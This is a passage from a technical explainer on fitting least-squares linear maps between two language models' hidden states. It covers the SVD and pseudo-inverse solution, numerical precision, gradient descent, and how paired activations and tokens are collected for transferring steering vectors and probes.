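# Fitting a Linear Map Between Two Models' Hidden States by Least Squares

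## What is a linear map between two models' hidden states, and what is it for?

A linear map between two models' hidden states is a matrix that converts the internal vectors of one neural network into approximations of the internal vectors of another. To fit it, researchers run the same inputs through both networks, without changing either, and record one vector from each network per input. They then choose the matrix that best predicts the second network's vectors from the first's, usually by least squares. With least squares, this is ordinary linear regression with thousands of input and output variables.

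The main use of such a matrix is to transfer findings from one model to another. Finding the direction in a model's internal space that corresponds to, say, a positive tone or a reply in French takes work, and a good enough map lets researchers convert that direction into a second model's space instead of searching for it again. The quality of the fit is also evidence about how similarly the two models organise information.

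### Hidden states, layers and width

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the token's vector and the vectors of the tokens before it, then adds that update to the token's vector. The resulting vector is the token's hidden state, or activation, at that layer. For transformers, the architecture of most language models, *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) defines the hidden state as the sum of the token's initial vector and all the updates so far. Researchers call this sum the residual stream. After the last layer, a matrix called the output head converts the final hidden state into a score for every possible next token.

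The length of the list is the model's width, which is constant across a model's layers but varies between models. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) examines models including Llama 8B, with 32 layers and a width of 4,096; Gemma 9B, with 42 layers and a width of 3,584; and Qwen 14B, with 48 layers and a width of 5,120. Larger models are not always wider. The largest model in that set, GPT-OSS 120B, has 116.8 billion parameters according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), but its width is only 2,880.

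We can picture a hidden state as a point in a space whose number of dimensions equals the model's width. A direction in that space is a pattern of increases and decreases across all the coordinates.

### Why the raw numbers cannot be compared

Most pairs of models have hidden states of different widths, and a list of 3,584 numbers can't be subtracted from a list of 4,096. Equal widths would not help much, because the coordinate axes are largely arbitrary. *SliceGPT* (2024) attributes this to a computational invariance of the transformer, meaning that an engineer can rotate all of a model's hidden states and adjust the weights to compensate without changing its output.

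The algebra is short. Take a block of the network that multiplies a state x (a row of numbers) by a weight matrix W_in, applies a nonlinear function σ, and multiplies by a second matrix W_out:

F(x) = σ(x W_in) W_out

Let Q be any orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection), so that QQᵀ is the identity. If we replace the state x by xQ, the first matrix by QᵀW_in and the second by W_out Q, the input to σ is xQQᵀW_in = xW_in, the same as before. The block's output is then F(x)Q, the old output in the new coordinates, which the next block takes as input. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) proves that a whole language model rotated this way gives the same outputs as the original on every input sequence. Comparing the two copies' hidden states number by number would therefore miss that the two models compute the same function.

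The argument works directly for transformers that use RMSNorm as the normalisation step before each block, because RMSNorm only rescales a vector by its overall size. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the coordinates. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this subtraction singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal, so applying an arbitrary rotation before LayerNorm no longer gives the same result as applying it after. *SliceGPT* avoids this problem by first converting LayerNorm networks to RMSNorm.

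The hidden states of two separately trained models will differ by more than a rotation. Even their scales can differ greatly. Sadeghi and Becker measured the average variance per coordinate among texts of the same class and found it was about 0.01 in a Llama model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in a Gemma model. Comparing two models' hidden states therefore requires first mapping one model's states into the other's space.

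### What the matrix can and cannot do

Call the model whose states are the input the source, A, with width d_A, and the model whose states are the output the target, B, with width d_B. Run n inputs through both. Stack the source states as the rows of a matrix X, with n rows and d_A columns, and the target states as the rows of Y, with n rows and d_B columns. Row i of X and row i of Y come from the same input. The fit is

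Y ≈ XW + b

where W has d_A rows and d_B columns, and b is a single row of d_B numbers added to every prediction. Least squares picks the W and b that minimise the sum over all pairs of ‖x_i W + b − y_i‖², and the singular value decomposition gives the answer in closed form. Many papers write states as columns instead, in which case their matrix is the transpose of W.

For example, if the source state is (2, 1), W has the rows (1, 0, 3) and (0, 2, 1), and b is (0, 0, 5), then the predicted target state is 2 × (1, 0, 3) + 1 × (0, 2, 1) + (0, 0, 5) = (2, 2, 12). Each row of W is what one unit of a source coordinate adds to the prediction, and each column holds the weights for computing one target coordinate as a weighted sum of all the source coordinates. Between Llama 8B and Gemma 9B, W has 4,096 × 3,584 entries, about 14.7 million.

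Multiplication by W can rotate or reflect the source states, stretching them in some directions and shrinking them in others. It can also flatten a direction completely, so that two source states differing only along that direction map to the same point. Adding b then shifts every point by the same amount. A strictly linear map sends zero to zero, so the map with b is called affine. Brychcín (2018), in *Linear Transformations for Cross-lingual Semantic Textual Similarity*, notes two ways to avoid treating b separately: append a constant 1 to every source state, so that b becomes an extra row of the matrix, or subtract each set's mean from its vectors beforehand, so that no shift is needed. Some papers say "affine" even for a matrix with no constant term.

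Both kinds of map keep straight lines straight (or collapse them to a point) and send the midpoint of two states to the midpoint of their images, so neither can capture a curved relationship. Suppose the source model had a coordinate for temperature, and the target had one for extremeness, high at both ends of the temperature range and low in the middle. No choice of W and b could produce extremeness from temperature, because the prediction for a mild day would have to be the average of the predictions for a freezing day and a scorching one, which should both be high.

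The models' widths also limit the map. A linear map from a model of width 2,880 into one of width 4,096 can cover at most 2,880 dimensions of the target space, leaving at least 1,216 uncovered. A map in the opposite direction must discard at least 1,216 dimensions of the source space.

### Steering vectors, probes and stitching

Work with these maps often uses steering vectors, which are directions added to a model's hidden states to change its behaviour. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) took 100 sentence pairs in English and another language from European Parliament proceedings. They averaged a model's hidden states over the tokens in the other language and subtracted the average over the English tokens. Adding the resulting direction to the hidden states makes the model answer in that language instead of English.

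A probe is also a direction, but it is used to score whether a concept is present in a hidden state, without adding anything to the model. The score is the dot product of the probe and the hidden state. Sadeghi and Becker computed such directions from Yelp reviews labelled positive or negative, using the hidden state at the last token of each review, and did the same for true and false answers to questions. On texts not used to compute the directions, their best probes across three models gave a randomly chosen example with the concept a higher score than one without it 96 to 98% of the time.

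Stitching uses the map to join two networks. The first model runs up to some layer, the map converts its hidden state, and the second model's remaining layers finish the computation. With two image classifiers, the early layers of the first would process a photograph of a cat, and the later layers of the second would have to produce the label "cat". This is a more demanding test than checking how close the converted vectors are to the second model's own, because the second model must produce the right output from them.

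### From bilingual dictionaries to language models

Fitting a matrix between two separately learned vector spaces became well known through machine translation. In *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation*, Mikolov, Le and Sutskever (2013) used word vectors, an earlier technology that gives each word one fixed vector, learned from the words that tend to surround it. They trained the English and Spanish vectors separately, each on text in its own language. When they plotted the words for numbers and animals, the arrangements in the two languages looked alike apart from a rotation and a change of scale.

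They then took the 5,000 most frequent English words, got Spanish translations from Google Translate, and fitted a matrix that minimised the squared distance between each mapped English vector and the vector of its translation. This is the same objective as above, but they minimised it by gradient descent (repeated small corrections). The best English-to-Spanish results came from English vectors of width 800 and Spanish vectors of width 200, so the method allowed unequal widths from the start. To translate a new word, they mapped its vector and chose the Spanish word whose vector was closest in direction.

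The test set was the next 1,000 English words by frequency. The nearest Spanish word was the dictionary translation 33% of the time, and the translation was among the nearest five 51% of the time. A baseline that matched words by spelling scored 13% and 24%. With vectors trained on several billion words of news text, the mapping scored 53% and 75%. The "almost 90%" in the paper's abstract is the top-five accuracy for roughly half of the test words, those whose mapped vectors landed closest to a Spanish word. The scoring counted synonyms as mistakes, so all these numbers probably understate translation quality. Many of the wrong answers were also close in meaning to the right one. For example, in the Spanish-to-English direction, the candidates for *imperio* (empire) were dictatorship, imperialism and tyranny.

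For rarer words, top-five translation accuracy was around 60% with vectors from the large corpora but only 25% with vectors from the small ones, so the quality of the two spaces mattered a great deal. English to Vietnamese translation reached only 10% top-one and 30% top-five accuracy. Mikolov and colleagues attributed this partly to the many synonyms in Vietnamese.

Soon afterwards, Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) applied a related idea inside deep networks. In *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, they cut image classifiers in two and attached the front of one to the back of another, AlexNet. With no map in between, the hybrid's first guess was wrong more than 99% of the time, as expected if each network's coordinates are arbitrary. They then added a trained linear layer at the join. With a front end trained on the same images as AlexNet, the error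 was 43% when the cut came after the first convolutional layer, equal to AlexNet's own error, and 50% after the fifth. A front end trained on pictures of places did worse at deeper cuts, with an error of 65% after the fifth layer. Lenc and Vedaldi trained the joining layer to reduce classification errors rather than to reproduce AlexNet's hidden states, so this was not a least-squares fit.

In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) turned stitching into a general method for comparing representations. They required the joining layer to be simple, because a powerful one could learn the task by itself and hide any mismatch. As a check, they stitched in an untrained network, and performance dropped sharply, especially at later layers. When two networks differed only in their random starting weights, replacing the early layers of one with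 those of the other raised error by at most about 3 percentage points.

In 2020, Conneau and colleagues aligned separately trained single-language models with a learned linear map, according to *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026). From 2024, researchers applied the same regression to large generative models. *CONTRANS* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2024) ran the same text through a small and a large model, fitted the matrix by least squares, and used it to transfer concept vectors for emotions and truthfulness from models with 7 billion parameters to models with 13 and 70 billion. This is Mikolov's regression, except that it maps hidden states, which depend on context, instead of fixed word vectors, and it needs no dictionary because the shared input text supplies the pairs.

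### Present uses

Most current work uses the map to transfer something from one model to another, most often steering vectors. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) treats steering a large model with vectors found in a small one as the standard application. Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, takes a direction that shortens reasoning in a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model and maps it into related models of up to 235 billion parameters. Sadeghi and Becker transfer probes as well as steering vectors, in both directions between three model families. Chen and colleagues transfer entire sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that break a hidden state into thousands of separate features and take a lot of computation to train. They saved 30 to 50% of the training computation at high levels of accuracy by starting the larger model's autoencoder from a mapped copy of the smaller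 model's.

Other researchers use a map to read one model's hidden states with components or tools built for another. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Ventriloquist LLMs*, convert one model's final hidden states and feed them to a second model's output head. On 100 multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 68% through the head of Llama3-8B, against 70% through its own, while Llama scored 48% through Qwen's head, against 58% through its own. The method works for only some pairs, and in their tests it failed almost entirely before the last one or two layers. The failure at earlier layers may depend on the pair and on the measure, since Chen and colleagues joined GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium at middle depth and got a hybrid that predicted text about as well as GPT-2 small alone. Vitenko took a tool that describes hidden states in words, built for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, and applied it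 to larger models. It worked only partly, since states rebuilt from its descriptions captured 33 to 39% of the variance, compared with 63% on the model it was built for.

The remaining use is comparing models for its own sake. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space Cross-Model Representational Alignment Without Weight Merging* (2026) reports least-squares maps for all 20 ordered pairs of five models. For inputs left out of the fit, the mapped vector's nearest neighbour among 32 candidates was the right one 70 to 97% of the time, compared with about 3% for guessing. Picking one of 32 is fairly easy, so maps that miss a lot of detail could still score this well. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) extends the comparison to language and vision models. It fits a rotation, then tests whether concept vectors from one model can steer another. Zhou and colleagues return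 to Mikolov's setting with modern models, each trained on a single language. They fit a rotation on translated sentences, then insert a rotated hidden state from the English model into a German model partway through a factual question. In most cases, the German model switches to the English model's answer.

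## How does the singular value decomposition give the best-fitting map?

Least squares has an exact solution, so fitting a map between two models requires no training run. Leaving the constant b aside for now, the error to minimise is

L(W) = ‖XW − Y‖²

which is the sum of the squared entries of XW − Y. Each column of W predicts one target coordinate, so this amounts to d_B separate regressions that all share the same X. Whether the problem is easy or hard depends mostly on X, and the singular value decomposition (SVD) splits X into directions that we can solve one at a time.

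### The normal equations

Suppose we change a candidate W by some matrix D. Multiplying out the square gives

‖X(W + D) − Y‖² = ‖XW − Y‖² + 2⟨D, Xᵀ(XW − Y)⟩ + ‖XD‖²

where ⟨ , ⟩ means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. If Xᵀ(XW − Y) has any non-zero entry, a small step D in the opposite direction lowers the error: the middle term is negative, and the last term is much smaller because it shrinks with the square of the step. At the minimum, therefore, Xᵀ(XW − Y) must be zero, or

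XᵀXW = XᵀY

These are the normal equations. Any W that satisfies them minimises the error, because the middle term is then zero for every change D. According to *The normal equations*, a section of an online textbook, they mean geometrically that the leftover error is perpendicular to the columns of X. No weighted sum of source coordinates could therefore account for any more of it.

The expansion also shows that any two best-fitting matrices differ by a matrix D with XD = 0. They therefore make the same predictions on the inputs used for the fit, but may differ on other inputs.

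If no source coordinate is an exact weighted sum of the others across the data, XᵀX has an inverse and the solution is unique:

W = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY

XᵀY measures how strongly each source coordinate varies with each target coordinate. On its own, it would count the same effect twice when two source coordinates rise and fall together. Multiplying by the inverse of XᵀX corrects for this overlap. The inverse does not exist when there are fewer pairs than source dimensions, and it is unreliable when some source coordinates are almost redundant.

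### Solving one direction at a time

The SVD writes the source states as X = UΣVᵀ. The columns v_i of V are perpendicular directions of length 1 in the source model's space. The matching column u_i of U has one entry per input, giving how far that input's state extends along v_i, scaled so that the column has length 1. Multiplying by the singular value σ_i restores the true scale, so Xv_i = σ_i u_i. The singular value is large if the states extend far along v_i and zero if none of them has any component in that direction. The number of non-zero singular values is the rank r of X.

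We can describe any W by where it sends each of these directions. Let c_i = v_iᵀW be the row of target coordinates that v_i turns into. Multiplying XW − Y by Uᵀ is a rotation or reflection, which leaves the total squared error unchanged but separates it by direction:

‖XW − Y‖² = Σ ‖σ_i c_i − u_iᵀY‖² + a remainder that does not depend on W

The sum runs over the r directions with non-zero singular values. Each term involves only its own c_i, and we can make it exactly zero by choosing

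c_i = u_iᵀY / σ_i

Putting the directions back together gives W = Σ v_i c_i, which in matrix form is

W = VΣ⁺UᵀY

The factors act from right to left. Uᵀ measures how much of the target states follows each pattern across the inputs. Σ⁺ divides each amount by the corresponding singular value, converting it to an amount per unit of source state. V then expresses the result in the source model's original coordinates.

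The product X⁺ = VΣ⁺Uᵀ is the pseudo-inverse of X, so the fitted map is W = X⁺Y. According to Higham's *What Is the Pseudoinverse of a Matrix?* (2023), Eliakim Moore introduced the pseudo-inverse in 1920 and Roger Penrose discovered it independently in 1955. When XᵀX has an inverse, X⁺ equals (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ, so the two formulas for W agree. In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) used X⁺Y to match the layers of two image classifiers.

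### The smallest of all the solutions

If a singular value is zero, the corresponding c_i does not appear in the error, so W could send that direction anywhere in the target space and fit the data equally well. The pseudo-inverse sets c_i = 0, because Σ⁺ leaves zero singular values at zero.

Setting c_i to zero wherever σ_i is zero gives the smallest W among all the minimisers. Because the v_i are perpendicular and have length 1, the squared size of W (the sum of its squared entries) equals Σ‖c_i‖² over all d_A directions. Every minimiser has the same c_i wherever σ_i is non-zero, and any other non-zero c_i would increase the sum, so exactly one minimiser has the smallest size.

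Suppose that two source coordinates are equal on every input and that the target has a single coordinate, equal to their sum. The weights (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) all predict the target perfectly. The pseudo-inverse returns (1, 1), the smallest solution, which has a squared size of 2 compared with 4 for the other two. The three sets of weights differ on the direction (1, −1), which raises the first coordinate and lowers the second, and they map it to 2, −2 and 0 respectively. No input varied in this direction, so the data can't show which answer is right, but 0 has the advantage that a direction absent from the fit adds nothing to the target state.

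### A worked example

Suppose two models of width 2 each process three inputs. The rows of X are the source states (2, 1), (1, 2) and (0, 0), and the rows of Y are the target states (3, 1), (3, −1) and (1, 0).

The normal equations use XᵀX, which has rows (5, 4) and (4, 5), and XᵀY, which has rows (9, 1) and (9, −1). The inverse of XᵀX is one ninth of the matrix with rows (5, −4) and (−4, 5). Multiplying this inverse by XᵀY gives W, which has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1).

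The SVD gives the same answer using the directions. The three states have components 3/√2, 3/√2 and 0 along (1, 1)/√2, the direction in which both source coordinates rise together. The vector of these components has norm 3, so the first singular value is 3, and dividing the vector by 3 gives u₁ = (1, 1, 0)/√2. The components along (1, −1)/√2 are 1/√2, −1/√2 and 0, so the second singular value is 1 and u₂ is (1, −1, 0)/√2.

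| Source direction v | Singular value σ | Target component uᵀY | After division by σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1)/√2 | 3 | (3√2, 0) | (√2, 0) |
| (1, −1)/√2 | 1 | (0, √2) | (0, √2) |

The first direction contributes v₁c₁, a matrix whose rows are both (1, 0). The second contributes a matrix with rows (0, 1) and (0, −1). Their sum is again W, with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1).

This W predicts (3, 1), (3, −1) and (0, 0). The first two are exact. The third is a distance of 1 from the true state (1, 0). No W could reduce this error, because the third input is the zero state and every linear map sends zero to zero.

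### Why small singular values cause trouble

Suppose the true relationship is Y = XW₀ + E. The noise E stands for everything in the target states that a linear map of the source states cannot explain. If the singular values are all non-zero, the fitted matrix differs from W₀ by X⁺E, and along direction v_i the error is

error in c_i = u_iᵀE / σ_i

The formula divides noise in Y by the singular values, just as it divides the signal. In the example, adding 0.3u₁ to the first column of Y changes W by 0.1 along v₁, while adding 0.3u₂ changes it by 0.3 along v₂. If the second singular value had been 0.01 instead of 1, the second change would have been 30.

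If the entries of E are independent with variance s², the expected squared error in W is d_B s² times the sum of 1/σ_i². In the example that sum is 1/9 + 1, so 90% of the expected squared error comes from the weaker direction. A direction whose singular value is a thousandth of the largest contributes a million times as much squared error as the strongest direction.

The amplified error in c_i does not show up in the fitted predictions, because predicting the states in X multiplies it by σ_i again, which cancels the amplification. A fitted map can therefore predict ordinary hidden states well but be very inaccurate along a weak direction. This matters for steering vectors and probes, which can point along a weak direction.

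### The constant term

For any given W, the b that minimises the squared error is the mean of y_i − x_iW, which equals ȳ − x̄W, where x̄ and ȳ are the mean source and target states. Substituting this b into the squared error leaves a regression of y_i − ȳ on x_i − x̄. So to include b, we only need to subtract the means, apply the SVD formula to the centred states, and then compute b from the resulting W.

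Appending a column of ones to X gives the same W and b as centring whenever the solution is unique. When it isn't, the two methods can give different maps, because the smallest solution with a column of ones minimises the size of W and b together, while centring minimises the size of W alone. For example, with a single pair of one-dimensional states, x = 2 and y = 3, centring turns both into zero, which gives W = 0 and b = 3. With a column of ones, the smallest solution of 2W + b = 3 is W = 1.2 and b = 0.6. Both maps fit perfectly, but a steering vector of length 1 becomes 0 with centring and 1.2 with the column of ones. Centring is the more sensible default here, since one pair contains no information about how y changes with x.

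Brychcín centres both sets of vectors, so leaving out b does not worsen the fit. Dong and colleagues call their CONTRANS map affine, but they derive its formula, VΣ⁻¹UᵀY, without including b or centring the vectors.

Omitting b affects mapped concept vectors because it changes W, even though b itself cancels when we subtract one mapped state from another. In the worked example, centring first gives a W with rows (2/3, 1) and (2/3, −1), and b = (1, 0). The leftover error disappears, but this was guaranteed with three pairs and three free numbers per target coordinate. This W maps the direction (1, 1) to (4/3, 0), whereas the map without b sends it to (2, 0), which is 50% longer. Without b, the fit has to account for the average offset between the models through W, which inflates the mapped differences.

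The documentation for NumPy's *linalg.lstsq* has an example with more points than parameters. It fits a line to (0, −1), (1, 0.2), (2, 0.9) and (3, 2.1) and finds a slope of 1 and an intercept of −0.95. Without the intercept, the best slope would be 0.59.

The effect of omitting b depends on the means of the hidden states. If some weighted sum of source coordinates has nearly the same non-zero value on every input, W can approximate b by scaling that sum, with little loss of prediction accuracy. Mapping a steering vector that changes the sum will then add a spurious multiple of b to the result. Dong and colleagues do not compare fits with and without b, so the effect on their concept vectors is unknown.

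By default, scikit-learn's *LinearRegression* fits an intercept. If the user turns that off, the data should already be centred. NumPy's function fits only the matrices it receives, so the user must centre them or add the column of ones.

### Numerical precision

The normal equations and the SVD give the same W in exact arithmetic, but they can give very different results on a computer. Because XᵀX = VΣ²Vᵀ, forming XᵀX squares every singular value and therefore the condition number. If the largest singular value of X is 10,000 times the smallest, the ratio for XᵀX is 100 million. Ordinary 32-bit floating-point numbers carry only about seven significant digits, so rounding can erase the smallest singular values of XᵀX.

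*Comparison of (direct) least squares algorithms*, from a course at the University of Pisa, demonstrates the problem with a matrix of four rows and three columns. The third column is the sum of the other two, except for a difference of 10⁻⁸ in one entry. The correct weights are 3, 4 and 5. The SVD recovers them to about six digits, as does the QR decomposition, which factors X into a matrix with orthonormal columns and a triangular matrix R. The normal equations give about −33.6, −32.6 and 41.6. These weights are off by almost exactly −36.6, −36.6 and +36.6, so nearly all of the error lies along the one direction with a tiny singular value. They still predict the data to within a millionth, so checking the predictions would not have revealed the error.

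The same thing happens with language models. *COALA* (Parkina and Rakhuba, 2025) studies compression, which replaces a weight matrix with a smaller approximation that behaves similarly on real hidden states. This also involves the matrix XᵀX. Using 64 text samples and a Llama 3 model with 1 billion parameters, the paper compares two methods that form XᵀX with one that uses QR, measuring errors against a 64-bit calculation. The methods that form XᵀX had large errors at every compression level tested. The paper links these errors to a sharp drop among the smallest singular values in several layers.

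They also give a small example of how the information disappears. Let X have the rows (1, 1) and (0, √ε), where ε is half the smallest number that changes 1 when added to it on the computer. The columns of X are different, but XᵀX has the rows (1, 1) and (1, 1 + ε), and the computer rounds the last entry to 1, which makes its two columns identical. For 32-bit numbers √ε is about 0.00024, so a singular value a few thousand times smaller than the largest can vanish. In 64-bit arithmetic the limit is around one part in 100 million, so accumulating XᵀX in 64-bit is a simple precaution.

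### Cut-offs for tiny singular values

Rounding errors also usually turn a singular value that should be zero into a tiny positive number, and dividing by it would produce enormous weights. An exercise in *The normal equations* illustrates this with a matrix whose rows are (1, 1), (0, 0) and (0, s). For s = 0.001, the pseudo-inverse contains entries of 1,000 and −1,000, which grow in magnitude without limit as s approaches zero. But when s is exactly zero, its only non-zero entries are two entries of 1/2.

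Programs therefore need a cut-off below which they treat a singular value as zero. NumPy's default is the largest singular value times the machine precision times the number of rows or columns, whichever is greater. PyTorch's *torch.linalg.lstsq* has a similar rule and uses the precision of the data's own number format, which can make the cut-off too high for large samples. For a million 32-bit hidden states, PyTorch's SVD routines would by default discard every direction whose singular value is below about 12% of the largest. With 64-bit numbers, the cut-off would be about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ times the largest. Without centring, the largest singular value may mostly reflect the mean state, so the cut-off may discard even more directions.

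On a GPU, according to the same documentation, PyTorch offers only a QR routine that assumes X has full rank and applies no cut-off. If X is nearly rank-deficient, the same call can therefore return different maps on different hardware. Setting the cut-off explicitly is safer. The cut-off must be squared before it is applied to the eigenvalues of XᵀX, because those are the squared singular values of X.

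These defaults only guard against rounding errors. Noise in the hidden states can make a direction useless even when its singular value is well above the default cutoff, which is why people truncate more aggressively or use ridge regression.

### Fitting on millions of tokens

Storing X quickly becomes impractical. Parkina and Rakhuba calculate that 100 texts of 2,048 tokens, at a width of 14,336, fill about 10.9 GB in 32-bit numbers. A million hidden states of width 4,096 would take about 16 GB, not counting the target states.

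The normal equations avoid this, because XᵀX and XᵀY are sums over inputs. A program can process a batch, add its contribution to both totals, and delete the states. For a map from Llama 8B to Gemma 9B, the two totals take about 250 MB in 64-bit numbers, regardless of the number of tokens. If the program also keeps running sums of the source and target states, it can compute their means and centre at the end by subtracting n times the product of the means. This subtraction loses precision when the means are large compared with the variation around them, but subtracting a rough mean from every state beforehand prevents that.

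Compression methods already accumulate such totals. *Low-Rank Correction for Quantized LLMs* (2024) accumulates them for two sets of hidden states and for the products between them, and *Swift-SVD* (2026) does so for layer outputs. The loss of precision still remains. *CoSpaDi* (2025) notes that XᵀX may in practice be ill-conditioned or have no inverse, and switches to a stabilised calculation when the standard factorisation fails.

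QR can also work in batches without forming XᵀX. The program computes the triangular matrix R for the first batch, stacks it on top of the second batch, computes a new R from the stack, and repeats this for each remaining batch. The final R has the same singular values as the full X. To fit a map, we run this procedure on X and Y placed side by side. The resulting triangular matrix contains R for the source states and, next to it, a block Z that summarises the target states. The solution is W = R⁺Z.

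QR can also be faster than forming XᵀX. In Parkina and Rakhuba's compression tests on Llama 3 8B with 128 samples, the QR method took about 1,800 seconds, compared with 3,600 and 4,200 for the two methods that formed XᵀX.

Fitting the map takes much less computation than collecting the data. *The normal equations* gives a count of about 2nd² + d³/3 arithmetic operations to solve for one target coordinate, for n pairs and d source dimensions. With a million tokens and the Llama and Gemma models above, computing XᵀX and XᵀY takes about 6 × 10¹³ operations, and solving for all 3,584 target coordinates adds less than 1%. A modern GPU can do this in seconds. Running the tokens through both models takes about 500 times as much arithmetic, based on the common estimate of two operations per parameter per token.

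### Gradient descent reaches the same map slowly

The alternative to the closed form is gradient descent, which Mikolov and colleagues used for their word vectors. Each step replaces W by

W − ηXᵀ(XW − Y)

where η is the step size. Every update is Xᵀ times something, so it can only change W along directions that the source states contain. If W starts at zero, its c_i stays at zero wherever σ_i is zero, and the process converges to the same smallest solution as the pseudo-inverse.

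The speed of gradient descent depends on the singular values. After k steps from zero with step size η, direction v_i has reached a fraction 1 − (1 − ησ_i²)ᵏ of its final value. In the worked example with η = 1/9, the direction with singular value 3 reaches its final value in one step, which makes the first column of W correct. The second column depends on the direction with singular value 1, which reaches a ninth of its final value after one step, 69% after ten and 99% after 40. A larger η would help only a little, because above 2/9 the direction with singular value 3 overshoots by more at each step and the process diverges. If the singular values differed by a factor of 1,000, setting η to 1/σ² for the largest singular value, as here, would require about 4.6 million steps to bring the weakest direction to 99%.

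The solution gradient descent finds also depends on where W starts. *On the Role of Initialization on the Implicit Bias* (2024) builds on the fact that gradient descent never leaves the space spanned by the data if it starts there. By the same argument, any part of the initial W outside that space stays unchanged. Linear layers in deep learning libraries typically start with small random weights, so they would send any direction absent from the data to a random place in the target space. A small penalty on the size of W removes this leftover part of the initial weights. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) shows that gradient descent then ends close to the smallest solution from any starting point.

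These properties suggest two possible explanations for a result in CONTRANS. Dong and colleagues fitted their maps on 2,000 texts from a Wikipedia dataset and report that the closed form generally beat gradient descent, but they give no figures, step sizes or starting weights. Gradient descent may have stopped before the weak directions converged, or random starting weights may have survived in directions that the data did not cover. They do not say whether they recorded one hidden state per text, but if they did, the 2,000 pairs would leave at least 2,096 of the 4,096 dimensions of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model uncovered.

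The closed form can predict worse on new inputs than gradient descent that stops early. It fits every direction completely, including weak ones dominated by noise, which early stopping leaves mostly unfitted. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) compares early stopping with ridge regression, which also shrinks the weak directions. It proves that, in the limit of very small steps, early stopping's expected squared error in the weights is never more than 1.69 times that of ridge when the ridge penalty is set to one over the training time.

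Gradient descent is still necessary when the goal isn't to minimize squared error. Csiszárik and colleagues joined image classifiers that had the same architecture but different random starting weights. Joining them with the least-squares map worked fairly well at many layers, but at several others the joined network's accuracy collapsed. Using gradient descent to train the joining layer to reproduce the second network's outputs worked much better, with almost no loss of accuracy on one of the three architectures. This training was most stable when it started from the least-squares map.

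## How are the paired activations collected, and which layers are matched?

To build X and Y, researchers choose the texts, the tokens whose states they record, and a layer in each model. Published studies make these choices very differently, and the choices affect where the map is accurate.

### Neutral text or text from the task

Many researchers fit the map on neutral text, meaning ordinary prose unrelated to the concept they want to transfer. Dong and colleagues chose Wikipedia text because almost all language models train on Wikipedia. Sadeghi and Becker also used Wikipedia sentences and kept them separate from their labelled reviews and questions. A map fitted on neutral text can be used for any concept, and a successful transfer is more convincing because the fit used no examples of the concept.

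The paired activations can also come from text for the task itself. In *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) fitted the map on the same contrasting texts that define the steering vector, such as prompts to pretend to be happy or sad. They expected this to give the closest match for the concept being steered. They also fitted maps on the texts of a different concept to test whether one map could work for several concepts.

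Sadeghi and Becker fitted their maps on neutral text. The maps predicted 48 to 70% of the variance on held-out neutral text, but only 13 to 47% on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment.

Gorbett and Jana measured a similar drop in classification accuracy with embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They trained a classifier on one model's vectors and then tested it on vectors mapped from another model. The table shows the range over three pairs of models. The generic text came from Wikipedia and film reviews.

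| Task | Map fitted on task text | On generic text | On generic text plus 128 task examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 92% | 71–86% | 88–89% |
| Encyclopaedia categories | 99% | 54–80% | 94–97% |
| Question types | 94–97% | 58–66% | 81–87% |

Gorbett and Jana conclude that the relationship between two models' outputs is largely independent of the task. The generic maps score far above chance, but their loss of 30 points or more on question types is too large to ignore. Since 128 examples recover most of that loss, mixing some task text into a neutral corpus seems a sensible default.

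The format of the text may matter too. Chen and colleagues fitted their maps on web text only and suggest further training for chat-formatted input. If the goal is to steer a chat assistant, the sample should probably include chats.

### Every token, the last token or an average

A text of 100 tokens gives 100 hidden states per layer. Chen and colleagues recorded all of them except those for special tokens, such as the marker that opens a text. This yields many pairs from little text and covers every position at which a steering vector might later act.

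Huang and colleagues kept only the last token's state, as did Sadeghi and Becker. No token's state draws on later tokens, so only the last state can reflect the whole text. But last tokens are an unusual sample. If every text is a complete sentence, most of them are full stops. Sadeghi and Becker used each sentence twice, once in full and once cut in half, which adds states from the middle of sentences. A map fitted on last tokens could still be less accurate at other tokens, which matters for steering methods that change the state at every token.

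Averaging over a text's tokens also gives one vector per text. Gorbett and Jana average final-layer states to measure how similar two models are, but not to fit the maps they use to generate text. If the target states were an exact affine function of the source states at every token, and both models split the text into the same tokens, the same function would relate the averages. With real data, averaging removes much of the variation within a text, so the fit depends mainly on differences between texts, such as topic.

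### Pairing tokens when two models split text differently

Using every token raises a problem that the last token and the average avoid. Each model has a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and two tokenizers may split the same word differently. Gorbett and Jana find that Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 agree on 92.5% of tokens, while Qwen3 and Gemma 3 agree on only 23%. (The agreement rate also predicts how well one model's states work with another's output head.)

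Their solution pairs tokens by character position. If a token of one model ends at character e, they pair it with the other model's first token k that ends at or after that character, meaning the one with the smallest end position e_k ≥ e.

Take the sentence "The cat purred." and suppose that one model splits "purred" into "pur" and "red" while the other keeps it whole. Counting spaces, the rule gives these pairs:

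| Token | Ends at character | Paired token | Ends at character |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 3 | The | 3 |
| cat | 7 | cat | 7 |
| pur | 11 | purred | 14 |
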